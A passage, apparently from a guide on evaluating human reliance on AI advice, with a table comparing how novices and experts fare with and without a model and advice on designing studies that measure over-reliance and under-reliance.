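| Model right, person wrong at first | 40 | 8 |
| Under-reliance rate | 30% | 25% |
| Model wrong, person right at first | 10 | 18 |
| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 50% |
| Person with model | 72 right | 87 right |

With equal numbers of novices and experts, people average 70 right answers alone and 79.5 with the model, but the experts do worse with the model than without it. Their over-reliance and under-reliance rates wouldn't show this problem either, because both are lower than the novices'. Experts do worse because they have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. The developer might have the model decline more often for experts, and look for ways to help novices accept the 12 right answers they turned down.

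To calculate the rates, people have to answer each question before they see the model's advice. Answering first can reduce their reliance on the advice, so the test should also include a group that sees it without answering first. On questions the model gets wrong, the harm from its advice is how far this group's accuracy falls below that of people working alone.

Those questions may be rare, and planted errors might not resemble the model's own. It is better to collect the model's real errors on a large set of questions, show participants more of them than they would normally meet, and then reweight the results to match the true error rate. Participants should also be free to look things up or say "I don't know", because a model that makes people stop doing either can cause harm that would not show up in a count of right answers.
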